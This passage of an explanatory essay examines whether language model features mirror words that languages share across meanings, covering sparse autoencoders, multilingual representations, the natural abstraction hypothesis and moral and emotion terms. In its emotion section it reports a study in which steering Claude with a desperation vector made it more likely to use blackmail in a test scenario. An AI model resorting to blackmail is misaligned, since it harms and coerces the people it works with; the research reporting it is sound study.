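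Sharing was about 38% in the model itself, 18% in an autoencoder with 16,000 features, and even lower in an autoencoder with 65,000. In the model itself, nearly 9% of the top neurons were shared across all 14 categories of another dataset, which sorts descriptions by topic.

These figures don't mean that the model confuses nouns with verbs, because a neuron that is highly active for all text will appear on every list, and a shared neuron can still respond more strongly to one category than another. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured how distinct each neuron's activity is across categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. For parts of speech, the average was 0.34 in the model, 0.54 in the smaller autoencoder and 0.60 in the larger one.

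Parts of speech are also very different from pairs like FINGER and TOE, because each category covers thousands of words and the lists would include neurons that respond to grammar as well as meaning. But the study illustrates that the amount of sharing depends heavily on the size of the dictionary, which is a problem for any test of colexification.

### Features shared across languages

Several studies suggest that language models use many of the same features across languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic reports that asking its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages activates the same core features for smallness and oppositeness. These activate a concept of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question. If a model instead had separate features for each language,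 a colexification in Spanish might have little effect on how it represents English words.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They found the features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and scored each by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages:

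H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the feature's activity in each of the five languages. A feature scores 1 if it is equally active in all five, 0.43 if it is equally active in only two, and 0 if it is active in only one. Scores were highest in the middle layers, and the pattern was the same in a model trained without English. The sharing therefore doesn't depend on English, although it could still reflect colexifications in the other languages.

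The most suggestive example involves Arabic *qalb*, "heart", which one model linked to "change" or "transformation". Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the model had recovered an old connection between the meanings, but shared spelling may be enough to explain the link. *Qalb* is written with the same letters as a common verb for turning something over, and the model received many Arabic words as small fragments.

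Researchers can test whether a shared representation affects what a model does by moving it from one prompt to another. In an example from *When Meanings Meet* (2026), a model translates the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, and the researchers average its internal vectors. They then insert the average while the model translates "skirt" between two other languages, with French as the target. If the model produces the French word for "mill", the vector must carry the concept in a form the model can use to produce French.

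*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) finds that a model is more likely to produce an inserted concept when the concept's representation is averaged over several languages. If each language had its own version of the concept, the averaged versions should have interfered with each other.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) instead finds that models trained mostly on English have English-centred representations of words that carry a lot of meaning, as well as language-specific representations. It supports the idea that smaller models share more between languages, whereas Anthropic reports that sharing increases with size. Both accounts could be partly right, because a model may contain a shared concept without using it to produce a particular word.

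### When one language splits a concept

A network's features could depend partly on whether its training languages give two meanings the same word or separate words. English *interest* can mean curiosity or money paid on a loan. French uses *intérêt* for both, but Chinese has separate words, so only the Chinese translation shows which sense is meant. *Beyond Bilingual* (2017) uses translations like these to teach a model the different senses of English words.

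Kinship is a convenient test because languages divide it differently. Hindi, for example, has separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, while English uses "uncle" for both. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked models for kinship terms in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right term from four options 91% of the time but produced an acceptable one only 36% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 78% and 24%.

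Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the models had some information about distinctions that English doesn't make with single words. They often failed to use it when they had to supply the term themselves. Pardasani and Singh caution that the gap doesn't prove the models had learned the words, since the multiple-choice version listed the candidates and didn't require writing in another script.

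Sometimes a language has no single word for a concept. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, compared Korean and English emotion words inside models trained on both languages. They measured how similar each word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language, using 4,000 combinations of model, method and sample for each language. Words without a one-word translation had weaker matches than other words in 94% of the combinations for Korean and 97% for English.

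The models therefore don't seem to represent an untranslatable word as equivalent to the nearest foreign word. But the study covers only 19 such words in Korean and 27 in English, and these words may match poorly partly because they are rare. The study also compares whole vectors, so it doesn't show which features the words share.

### A direct test

Nobody appears to have compared how much the features of two meanings overlap with how often languages use one word for both. A good test would start with a network trained almost entirely on English, such as GPT-2 small, to limit the influence of other languages. The two meanings in each pair should have separate English words with no shared parts. About 100 of the pairs should share a word in at least five language families, as LEAF and FEATHER or FINGER and TOE do.

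Each pair of meanings that languages often colexify would need a control pair that they rarely colexify, even though CLICS has good data on both meanings. The two pairs should match in part of speech, word frequency, similarity of context, and how often the words appear together in a passage. They should also match in how related people judge the meanings to be, using ratings averaged over several languages, as Rubehn and List did. A separate group of opposites and other close alternatives would show whether networks share fewer features between meanings that languages avoid putting under one word.

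The network would then read many ordinary sentences that make each concept clear. For each concept, researchers would average the strength of every feature and leave out the features that are active for almost all words. They could then measure how much two concepts share:

sharing = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average strengths of feature i for the two concepts. Suppose FINGER has the features "digit" at strength 2 and "hand" at strength 3, while TOE has "digit" at 2 and "foot" at 3. The smaller strengths for each feature add up to 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 and the larger ones to 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, so the sharing is 2/8 = 0.25.

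This measure would miss separate features that point in similar directions, so researchers should also calculate the cosines between the features specific to each concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing the directions that rebuild the vector (the d's in the loss function), because the weights that determine when a feature is active don't reliably reflect its meaning. These cosines need a baseline from the same dictionary, because *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that features in Gemma 2 2B already have closer neighbours than random directions would.

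The test would also need to measure how often features are active together, because *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that this groups the features for colours, days and temperature more easily than the cosines between their directions do. The test is also worth repeating with several autoencoders, since their features can differ even when the training data is the same (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). A pair of meanings that shares features in only one autoencoder would be weak evidence.

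With these measurements, a regression could estimate whether colexification predicts sharing beyond the other factors:

sharing = β₀ + β₁ · log(1 + families) + β₂ · relatedness + β₃ · similarity of context + β₄ · co-occurrence + error

β₁ is the term that matters. Each concept may belong to several pairs, as in Mathewson's comparison of distances in NLLB-200, so researchers should test β₁ by shuffling the concepts rather than treating the pairs as independent.

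A clearly positive β₁ in the English network would mean that features follow the human pattern more closely than relatedness and shared contexts predict. If β₁ were positive only without controls for those two factors, relatedness would be the better explanation. If it were positive only in multilingual networks, they would probably have learned the pattern from their training languages. Harrasse and colleagues released models with known training languages, which would help check this.

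Meanings that share a word probably share features mostly because the meanings are related. If so, opposites should also share many features, even though languages rarely give them one word. Comparing networks of different sizes would show how much of the remaining overlap occurs because a network lacks the space to represent each meaning separately, since that part should shrink as networks grow.

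The last step would be to change the features and see what the model does. This test matters because, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows, an autoencoder can learn the right direction for a feature that then almost never becomes active. Researchers could switch off the features specific to FINGER while the model completes "He wore the wedding ring on his". If FINGER and TOE depend on the same remaining features, the probability of *toe* should rise more than that of an equally related word that languages seldom colexify with *finger*. If both probabilities rise equally, the sharing has no special link to colexification.

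## Does the resemblance support the natural abstraction hypothesis?

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. His 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* uses the example of a gear. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but we only need its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth thinks that for most physical systems, only a short summary of the system matters far away from it, because noise wipes out the other details along the way.

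The post divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that short summaries like this exist for most physical systems. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learners, including people and neural networks, will come to use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as TREE and CAR.

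Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, networks might all find the same summaries while people rely on concepts that depend on their bodies and customs. Wentworth hopes that all three are true, because people's values concern things like trees and other people. It would be easier to tell an AI system what we want if it already had concepts of those things.

Wentworth proposed testing the hypothesis with simulations. Researchers would calculate which information matters at a distance, check whether people recognise it as a familiar concept, and train networks to see whether they learn it. Comparing networks with colexifications skips the calculation, so it can show that networks and languages group concepts similarly, but not that they do so because both reflect the information that matters at a distance.

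### Natural latents

A *latent* is something that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. One is mediation, which means that once we know the latent, the observed parts of a system tell us nothing more about each other. The other is redundancy, which means that we can work out the latent from any one of the parts. For a latent Λ and two parts, X₁ and X₂, the conditions are:

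mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here P is probability, H is the uncertainty about Λ (in bits) that remains after seeing one part, and ε is a small allowance for error.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both types equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 100. The type of coin is a natural latent over the two batches. Anyone who knows the type learns nothing about the second batch from the first, and either batch alone makes the type practically certain. If each batch were a single flip, redundancy would fail, because one flip leaves 0.47 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about the type.

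The number of heads in the first batch is not a natural latent. It satisfies mediation, because once the number is known, the order of the flips doesn't help predict the second batch. But it fails redundancy, because the second batch isn't enough to determine whether the number was 88 or 91.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that you can work out a natural latent from any latent that satisfies mediation. Suppose Alice tracks the type of coin, while Bob tracks the number of heads in the first batch. Alice can be confident that Bob's number reveals the type, because a count like 88 heads out of 100 is enough to identify the coin. Among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones are guaranteed to be recoverable from all the others. If Alice's latent depended on details of both batches, Bob's latent might not determine it, because he might be tracking only one batch.

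FINGER could be a natural latent over individual fingers. Someone who knows what fingers are like in general learns little about one finger from the details of another, and a good look at any finger reveals most of what fingers have in common.

The theorem assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the same observations, and that they divide those observations into the same parts. People and networks often observe different things. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of a system with a black-and-white camera, which has no use for some of the summaries that a system with a colour camera would find.

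### Objections and replies

The most detailed critique, Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* (2023), came before this theorem. It separates the idea that learners use similar abstractions from the idea that there is a roughly discrete set of them. A gear's speed and temperature are plausible natural abstractions, but a weighted sum of the two isn't. If every such mixture were just as natural, two learners could easily settle on slightly different ones. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that no theorem showed that natural abstractions are discrete or that learners use them. Wentworth broadly agreed. The 2025 theorem guarantees that one learner's natural latent can be worked out from another learner's latents, but it doesn't show that trained networks contain natural latents.

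Another objection is that the definitions depend on how we describe a system. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so this information is redundant. But physicists could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, so we have strong reason to divide the world into local regions. The critics were tentatively unconvinced, since the centre of mass also seems reasonable to track.

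Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that some of the theorems concerned infinite distances, whereas useful concepts have a limited range. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with this objection too. The 2025 theorem applies to finite sets of observations and allows for approximation.

The most important objection for colexification is that the theory doesn't describe how a learner stores a concept. Some mathematical functions scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can unscramble it in practice, even though they lose no information. Two learners could therefore store the same information in different forms, with neither able to translate the other's. Wentworth agreed and said he was already working on this.

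Natural latents are still defined by information alone, so the theory doesn't predict whether a network's vectors for FINGER and TOE should be similar. A network could store both concepts in perpendicular directions or in almost the same direction and satisfy the definition either way.

### What the hypothesis predicts about shared words

People can have the same concepts and still use different words. Spanish speakers use *dedo* for both fingers and toes but can tell them apart, and English speakers know what the two have in common. FINGER could be a natural latent over fingers, TOE over toes, and DIGIT over both. *Dedo* would then match one natural latent and *finger* another, so neither language would count against the hypothesis. Similarly, Wentworth accepts that some people distinguish more kinds of snow than others, but expects each of those concepts to be unambiguous.

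This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to test with vocabulary alone. Still, if there are relatively few natural abstractions, unrelated languages should repeatedly use the same limited set of categories. The colexifications that recur across dozens of families fit this expectation. The hypothesis would have a problem if languages often had basic words for arbitrary collections, such as a single word for thumbs and lakes.

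The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts distances inside a network only if we also assume that learners converge on both the concepts and how similar they are. Languages would then tend to use one word for similar concepts that speakers seldom need to distinguish, and networks would represent many of the same pairs as similar. Both would reflect the same similarities, even though languages divide concepts into words differently. Colexified concepts are close together in NLLB-200, as this account predicts, but that is mainly evidence for the added assumption.

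Networks that confuse colexified concepts would fit the hypothesis less well than networks that only represent them as similar. If FINGER and TOE are both natural abstractions, a capable network should be able to tell them apart, however many languages use one word for both. A network that constantly mixed them up would seem to have learned DIGIT but not the two narrower concepts.

### Four explanations for the same pattern

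Networks could resemble languages for at least four reasons. A multilingual model might learn the pattern from text in languages that use one word for both concepts. It might pick up the ambiguities of English, which often makes up much of a model's training text. Colexification and the model's distances between concepts might both reflect ordinary relatedness, some of which comes from custom, as with SALT and PEPPER. Or both might reflect the structure of the world, such as the similarity between fingers and toes.

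The table shows whether each explanation alone predicts a link between how close two concepts are in a network and how many language families use one word for both.

| Explanation | Network trained only on English, using pairs with separate English words | Network trained on many languages but not English | Network trained on pictures without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in colexifying languages | No link | Link | No link |
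| English ambiguity | No link | No link | No link |
| Ordinary relatedness | Link | Link | Link only if related things look alike |
| Structure of the world | Link | Link | Link, for visible things |

Researchers could test directly whether models absorb colexifications from other languages. They would train two small models on the same English and Spanish text, but in one model's copy they would replace *dedo* with two invented words, one for fingers and one for toes. If English *finger* and *toe* ended up closer together in the model trained on the original text, the Spanish word must have caused the difference.

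With existing models, researchers could use language families that were missing from the training text. For each pair of concepts, they would count the training families and the unseen families that colexify it, then test whether the second count helps predict the model's distances after controlling for the first. But gaps in the data could produce a false positive. The third version of CLICS overlooked even Spanish *dedo*, so the count of training families might miss a colexification that the model had encountered thousands of times in training.

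The experiment on pairs like HAIR and FEATHER only partly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, because its newer models may have been trained on some of the languages that use one word for both concepts.

English ambiguity is easier to deal with. The simplest solution is to use only pairs of concepts that have separate English words. Another is to describe each concept instead of naming it, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, it gave exactly the expected word 89% of the time.

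The vectors that the model formed from these descriptions correlated with people's similarity ratings at up to 0.78, compared with 0.46 for fastText. Researchers could use the same method for the concepts in CLICS. English would still have some influence, because the model uses each vector to predict an English word, and two meanings of *bat* lead to the same word.

Relatedness is much harder to separate from the structure of the world. People may rate FINGER and TOE as similar because fingers and toes really are similar, so controlling for these ratings would also remove some of the effect that the hypothesis predicts. If no effect remained, that would not show that the world's structure was irrelevant.

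Opposites have highly similar text vectors, which suggests that relatedness explains much of the pattern in the distances. This doesn't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, since languages may give opposites separate words because of the needs of communication rather than the concepts themselves.

Networks trained only on pictures are the best test of whether the structure of the world matters. Text in any language can hardly explain why vision networks, including one trained without language, helped Brochhagen and colleagues predict colexification. But people decide what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame, so even these networks learned from scenes that people had selected. Footage from cameras that nobody aims would depend less on human choices. Like photographs, though, it would help only with visible things, and couldn't explain why languages often use one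 word for MOON and MONTH.

### How much do languages vary?

If human concepts are natural abstractions, speakers of different languages should organise meanings in similar ways. Lewis and colleagues found more support for this within subject areas, such as how foods relate to each other, than between them, such as how food relates to religion. They used Wikipedia and essays that 38,500 people had written in English as a foreign language. In the essays, the correlation between the patterns for two native languages was about 0.06 higher within clusters of related words than between clusters. The difference was small but very consistent across pairs of languages.

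The essays were all in English, but they also contained traces of each writer's native language. These traces were weaker in high-scoring essays but did not disappear. If people carry associations from one language into another, it would not be surprising if multilingual models did too.

Lewis and colleagues also sorted words into ten groups by concreteness and found that more concrete groups had more similar patterns across languages, with correlations of 0.82 for Wikipedia and 0.78 for the essays. This fits Wentworth's account, in which natural abstractions are mainly summaries of physical systems. An earlier study by Thompson and others found no relation between concreteness and agreement across languages, but it covered only 21 subject areas and compared each word with just its 100 nearest neighbours.

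Even very concrete words varied between languages. Lewis and colleagues studied 22 basic words, such as "water" and "sun", from an earlier study that had argued for a universal structure. For 20 of them, languages spoken closer together had more similar patterns. Speakers of neighbouring languages share climates, landscapes and customs, and their languages also borrow from each other, so we can't tell from this result whether the world or culture causes the variation.

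Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, looked more closely at the possible causes. They took fastText vectors for 1,016 concepts in 53 languages and described each concept by its distances from reference words, using three different sets of these words. The first set represented 13 dimensions that earlier brain research had linked to meaning, including colour, taste, movement, number and emotion. The second set was all 1,016 concepts, and the third was each concept's 100 nearest neighbours.

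Languages were most similar when Fu and colleagues compared them using the 13 dimensions. The average correlation between two languages was about 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the whole list and 0.32 for the nearest neighbours (converted from the paper's averages back to ordinary correlations). The 13 dimensions also did better than almost all of 10,000 random sets of 13 dimensions. If many languages rely on the same few dimensions, those dimensions are the kind of short shared summary that supporters of the hypothesis hope to find. But the dimensions came from research on human brains, so other learners might not share them.

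Lewis and colleagues found more agreement within clusters than between them. The lower agreement for nearest neighbours does not necessarily contradict this, because the measures differ. A comparison with the whole list includes easy distinctions, such as animals being more like other animals than like numbers, which raise the agreement between almost any two languages. Lewis and colleagues separated those broad relations from those within a cluster.

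Fu and colleagues also compared their distances with colexifications in 2,681 languages from CLICS. Distances along the 13 dimensions matched the colexification map better than nearly all the random alternatives. The result was similar when they used only the 1,813 languages from outside Eurasia. The fastText vectors came from a separate set of 53 languages, chosen from a list that focuses on northern Eurasia, so the networks were mostly not trained on the languages they were compared with.

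This is a fairly direct test with largely unseen languages, and it counts against the idea that networks match only the colexifications they have read. It doesn't rule out relatedness as an explanation. The training languages also share many colexifications with the rest of the world, and beating random reference words doesn't necessarily mean the match was close.

Differences in climate helped explain differences in meaning between languages, even after accounting for geographical, linguistic and cultural distance. Ratings from 253 speakers of eight languages gave similar results. Supporters of the hypothesis can accept this, since people don't need a concept of snow until they encounter it. Sceptics can say it shows that the concepts people use depend on where they live as well as on what exists.

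### Do different networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite research on similarities between networks as evidence that learners converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024), the best-known version of this idea, proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality, and that more capable networks are more alike. None of this research uses colexifications, so it is only indirect evidence about whether networks confuse the concepts that languages put under one word. But if a network trained on pictures and a network trained on text organise things in the same way, the text alone is less likely to have produced the pattern.

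Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision network. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many items were on both lists:

agreement = number of shared neighbours / 10

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.135 for one pair of networks, which means their lists of ten neighbours shared 1.35 items on average. That is far more than the 0.1 or so expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differed.

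Koepke and colleagues then increased the number of items to 15 million, and agreement fell to 0.008. With so many items, the nearest neighbours are much more alike. For a photograph of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same position, while the language model's might be captions about the same model of car. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still agreed. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but not the same detailed organisation within them.

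The result with 15 million pictures may be less damaging for colexification than it seems, because distinguishing FINGER from TOE requires a level of detail closer to that of the original test with 1,024 pictures. A concept's ten nearest neighbours are about 0.6% of the 1,730 concepts in CLICS, and ten neighbours were about 1% of the pictures in the original test. But even in that test, the two networks shared only one or two neighbours out of ten, so they could easily differ on which body part is most like a finger.

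*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two problems with the usual measures of similarity. With some measures, networks with longer vectors look more alike even if they are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to get higher scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 pairs of layers, so the best match can score high by chance.

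To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured the best score that arose by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were near each other, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, the researchers behind the original hypothesis responded positively to the work.

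The pattern resembles the finding that languages agree more within subject areas than between them, but the resemblance may be superficial. Koepke and colleagues argue that these tests used so few items that the "local" agreement is really agreement on broad categories. For comparisons with colexification, the correction suggests checking whether TOE is among the nearest neighbours of FINGER, instead of expecting the cosines to match across networks.

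Some similarity between networks doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights had an average similarity of 0.864 on one common measure, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Random weights contain no information about the world, so the similarity between untrained models must come from their design, their input or the measure. High similarity between trained models is therefore informative only if it exceeds what untrained models would show, or if it appears between networks with very different designs.

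*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original hypothesis is about the strongest kind of agreement between networks, but the evidence for it is about shared neighbours, one of the weakest kinds. Two networks can match on which concepts are neighbours without matching on the distances between them, let alone having the same concepts.

Recent evidence is mixed. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models no longer become more like vision networks as they improve. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that they still do if the captions are clean and informative. Even then, vision and language models agreed much less with each other than models trained on the same kind of data did. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also finds that vision and language models converge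 on a common organisation that reflects fine distinctions in people's judgements.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes further by examining how representations affect a network's output. It finds the direction that most increases a language model's tendency to produce each word, and the direction that most increases an image classifier's tendency to choose each class. The two sets of directions match fairly well after a single rotation, which the study fits on only some of the words.

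A rotation leaves every angle unchanged, so if two networks matched perfectly after a rotation, any two concepts would have the same cosine in both. A pair that was unusually close in the language model would then be unusually close in the vision model too. The real match is only approximate, but the original hypothesis requires this kind of agreement, which is stronger than a few shared neighbours.

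The study also took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the internal representation of one part of an image in a model that processes both images and text. The second model then reported a different object in that part of the image, which shows that the shared organisation affects what the model does. People chose the words and image classes, so the result doesn't show that the networks would have formed these concepts on their own.

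Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared 67 language models and found that those best at identifying concepts from descriptions organised the concepts more similarly to one another. The models probably learned from much of the same human writing, so this is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than agreement between vision and language models.

Two critiques question what any of these scores can show about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data have similar structures, but argues that this doesn't justify concluding that they are approaching an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that we need a better way to determine what a representation is about. Two networks might both place FINGER near TOE because they have learned anatomy or because photographers crop hands and feet in similar ways,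 and a similarity score could not show which.

### How far this moves the hypothesis

Evidence supports a hypothesis only if we would be less likely to see it if the hypothesis were false. Suppose someone thinks the natural abstraction hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. They think there is a 95% chance that colexified concepts would be closer together in a translation model if it were true, and an 85% chance if it were false, because ordinary relatedness would usually produce the same result. Finding that the concepts are closer should then raise their confidence from 50% to about 53%. These percentages are invented, but almost any reasonable choice leads to a small change.

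We would learn more from a network that had never received human language. If the same person gave such a network an 80% chance of matching colexifications if the hypothesis were true and 40% if it were false, a match would raise their confidence from 50% to 67%. The vision networks that helped to predict colexification are a step in this direction, as are the small networks that developed human-like colour categories without reading any text. Together with the agreement between text and vision models, these results are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because they make it unlikely that networks resemble people only by copying human words.

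The sceptics' best reply is that all these learners had human help. The colour networks received colours in a form based on human vision, and the vision networks learned from pictures people had taken. Even languages from unrelated families are not fully independent of each other, because their speakers all have human brains, hands and feet. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general, and suggest that psychology may be more useful for finding concepts that even people don't share.

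*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, proposes a more modest claim that fits these results at least as well. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because they face similar pressures, although their ancestors were very different. In the same way, learners might develop the same concepts in similar environments and under similar pressures, but different ones when their design or training differs. On this view, people and current networks would often agree about FINGER and TOE, but their agreement would be little reason to expect the same of a very different kind of AI system.

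The two hypotheses differ most clearly on whether the link between a network's distances and colexification should survive changes in the network's design, senses and goals. If convergence is robust, the link should survive even large changes, but if convergence is fragile, modest ones might break it. The colour experiments suggest some fragility, since networks that learned to communicate successfully didn't always develop human-like categories.

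Colour is also the hardest case for the idea that natural abstractions are discrete. Shades vary continuously, and vocabularies with very different boundaries can be equally efficient, so learners have no obvious reason to choose exactly the same boundaries. The hypothesis is more plausible for concepts like fingers and toes, because almost nothing falls between them and learners don't have to decide where to draw the line.

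## Are safety-relevant concepts as distinct inside networks as people expect?

Honesty, harm and obedience have much less clear boundaries than fingers and toes. AI developers still tend to treat them as separate targets. They train a model to be honest, to refuse harmful requests and to follow instructions, and they may build a separate monitor for each kind of failure. If some of these concepts overlap inside the model, changing one could affect another. Human languages provide some hints about where to look for overlaps.

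### Moral and safety terms across languages

The table shows how many links the fourth version of CLICS has for several pairs of concepts. The figures come from its pages *Concept CORRECT (RIGHT)*, *Concept BAD*, *Concept DANGER*, *Concept HEAR* and *Concept BE ANGRY*. For comparison, FINGER and TOE have 155 links.

| Pair | Links |
|---|---|
| STRAIGHT and CORRECT | 154 |
| GOOD and CORRECT | 107 |
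| TRUE and CORRECT | 48 |
| BAD and WRONG | 37 |
| DANGER and FEAR | 36 |
| HEAR and OBEY | 29 |
| BE ANGRY and EVIL | 1 |

Using one word for HEAR and OBEY is more widespread than the pair's 29 links suggest. In the third version of CLICS, the pair had 33 entries from 20 language families, while FINGER and TOE had four times as many entries from only 29 families. Polish *słuchać*, Hawaiian *lohe* and Yaqui *jikkaja* all cover hearing and obeying. English *obey* comes from a Latin verb based on *audire*, "to hear", and parents who complain that a child never listens usually mean that the child doesn't obey.

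CLICS shows that Finnish *oikea*, Hungarian *igaz* and Welsh *cywir* mean both "true" and "correct". These concepts are close but not identical. CLICS defines CORRECT as "in accordance with expectations", so a student who gives the answer in the examiner's key is correct in this sense even if the key is wrong.

CLICS is little help with HONEST, which is not among the concepts linked to STRAIGHT on the third version's *Concept STRAIGHT* page. The nearest is FAITHFUL, which the database defines as "steadfast in affection". Dictionaries are more helpful. Manx *jeeragh* can mean "straight", "honest", "just" or "true", according to Omniglot's *Directly Straight*. The online dictionary of the Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation, in Oregon, translates *tk̓ʷíikʷ* as "straight, correct, honest, moral". The entry's examples include a straight pole and a man who is "going straight"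 because he has stopped drinking.

German *böse* is a textbook example of one word for ANGRY and EVIL, but CLICS has hardly any data on the pair. The *Concept ANGRY* page in its third version lists no colexifications. CLICS does record one word for a related pair, ANGER and BAD, in four languages from four families, including *lyok* in Komi and *droug* in Breton.

BAD and EVIL have the opposite problem. They had 52 links on the third version's *Concept EVIL* page and have 749 in the fourth. Much of the increase probably comes from word lists with the entry "bad or evil", which the new version splits in two, as it does "arm or hand". CLICS has such an entry for Kugu Nganhcara, an Australian language. Unlike "arm or hand", "bad or evil" may just be a loose English label for a word that means "bad".

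The evidence on SAFETY and SECURITY comes from dictionaries. English *safety* usually concerns accidents and *security* usually concerns attackers, but German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *ānquán* cover both. So do Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança*, which ConceptNet lists as equivalents of *safeness*. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the change was hard to express in German because the obvious translation of both names is the same.

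These gaps are partly due to how the database selects concepts. *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the fourth version keeps only the 1,800 concepts that appear in the most word lists. This favours concepts like WATER over concepts like HONEST.

### Emotion words

Emotions are the best-studied abstract concepts in this field. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) used an earlier version of CLICS with 2,474 languages and 2,439 concepts, 24 of them emotions. They built one network of colexifications for all the languages and another for each of 20 language families. They then used a program to divide each network into clusters of emotions more closely linked to one another than to the rest.

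Emotion concepts clustered very differently across language families. ANXIETY was close to FEAR in Tai-Kadai languages, but closer to GRIEF and REGRET in Austroasiatic languages. ANGER clustered with ENVY in Nakh-Daghestanian languages, but with HATE, BAD and PROUD in Austronesian ones. Some Austronesian languages use one word for PITY and LOVE.

Jackson and colleagues measured the agreement between two language families with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if their clusters are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. Sparse networks can artificially lower the index, so they repeated the comparison using only clusters that were more alike than chance would explain. The averages rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours, which still left a clear gap. Geographically closer families tended to have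 more similar clusters, but the correlation was weak (about 0.26).

The language families had more in common at a broader level. Two hundred people rated the emotions on six dimensions, and Jackson and colleagues tested how well each dimension predicted the clusters. Valence, meaning how pleasant an emotion is, was the best predictor overall, followed by activation, meaning how much it arouses the body. One of these two was the best predictor in every family they could test. Dominance, certainty, sociability and the tendency to approach or avoid something were much weaker predictors.

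The test may favour valence and activation, though. It measured how well each dimension distinguished the emotion clusters from five neutral words, such as "ordinary" and "indifferent", and neutral words are by definition neither pleasant nor arousing. But a later study, *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network* (Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023), also suggests that pleasantness is important. It found that the most central concepts were GOOD, WANT, BAD and LOVE.

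Language models seem to have a similar broad arrangement. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, then averaged its internal vectors for each emotion. The two main axes roughly matched valence and activation. The vectors also affected behaviour. Adding the desperation vector made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario.

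This matches the structure that language families share, but English text about emotions contains a lot of information about pleasantness, so a model could easily learn that structure from its training data. Comparing the details that vary between families, such as whether ANXIETY is closer to FEAR or to GRIEF, would be more telling. If a model always followed the English pattern, it might represent the emotions of Vietnamese or Tagalog speakers less well.

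### What "distinct" could mean

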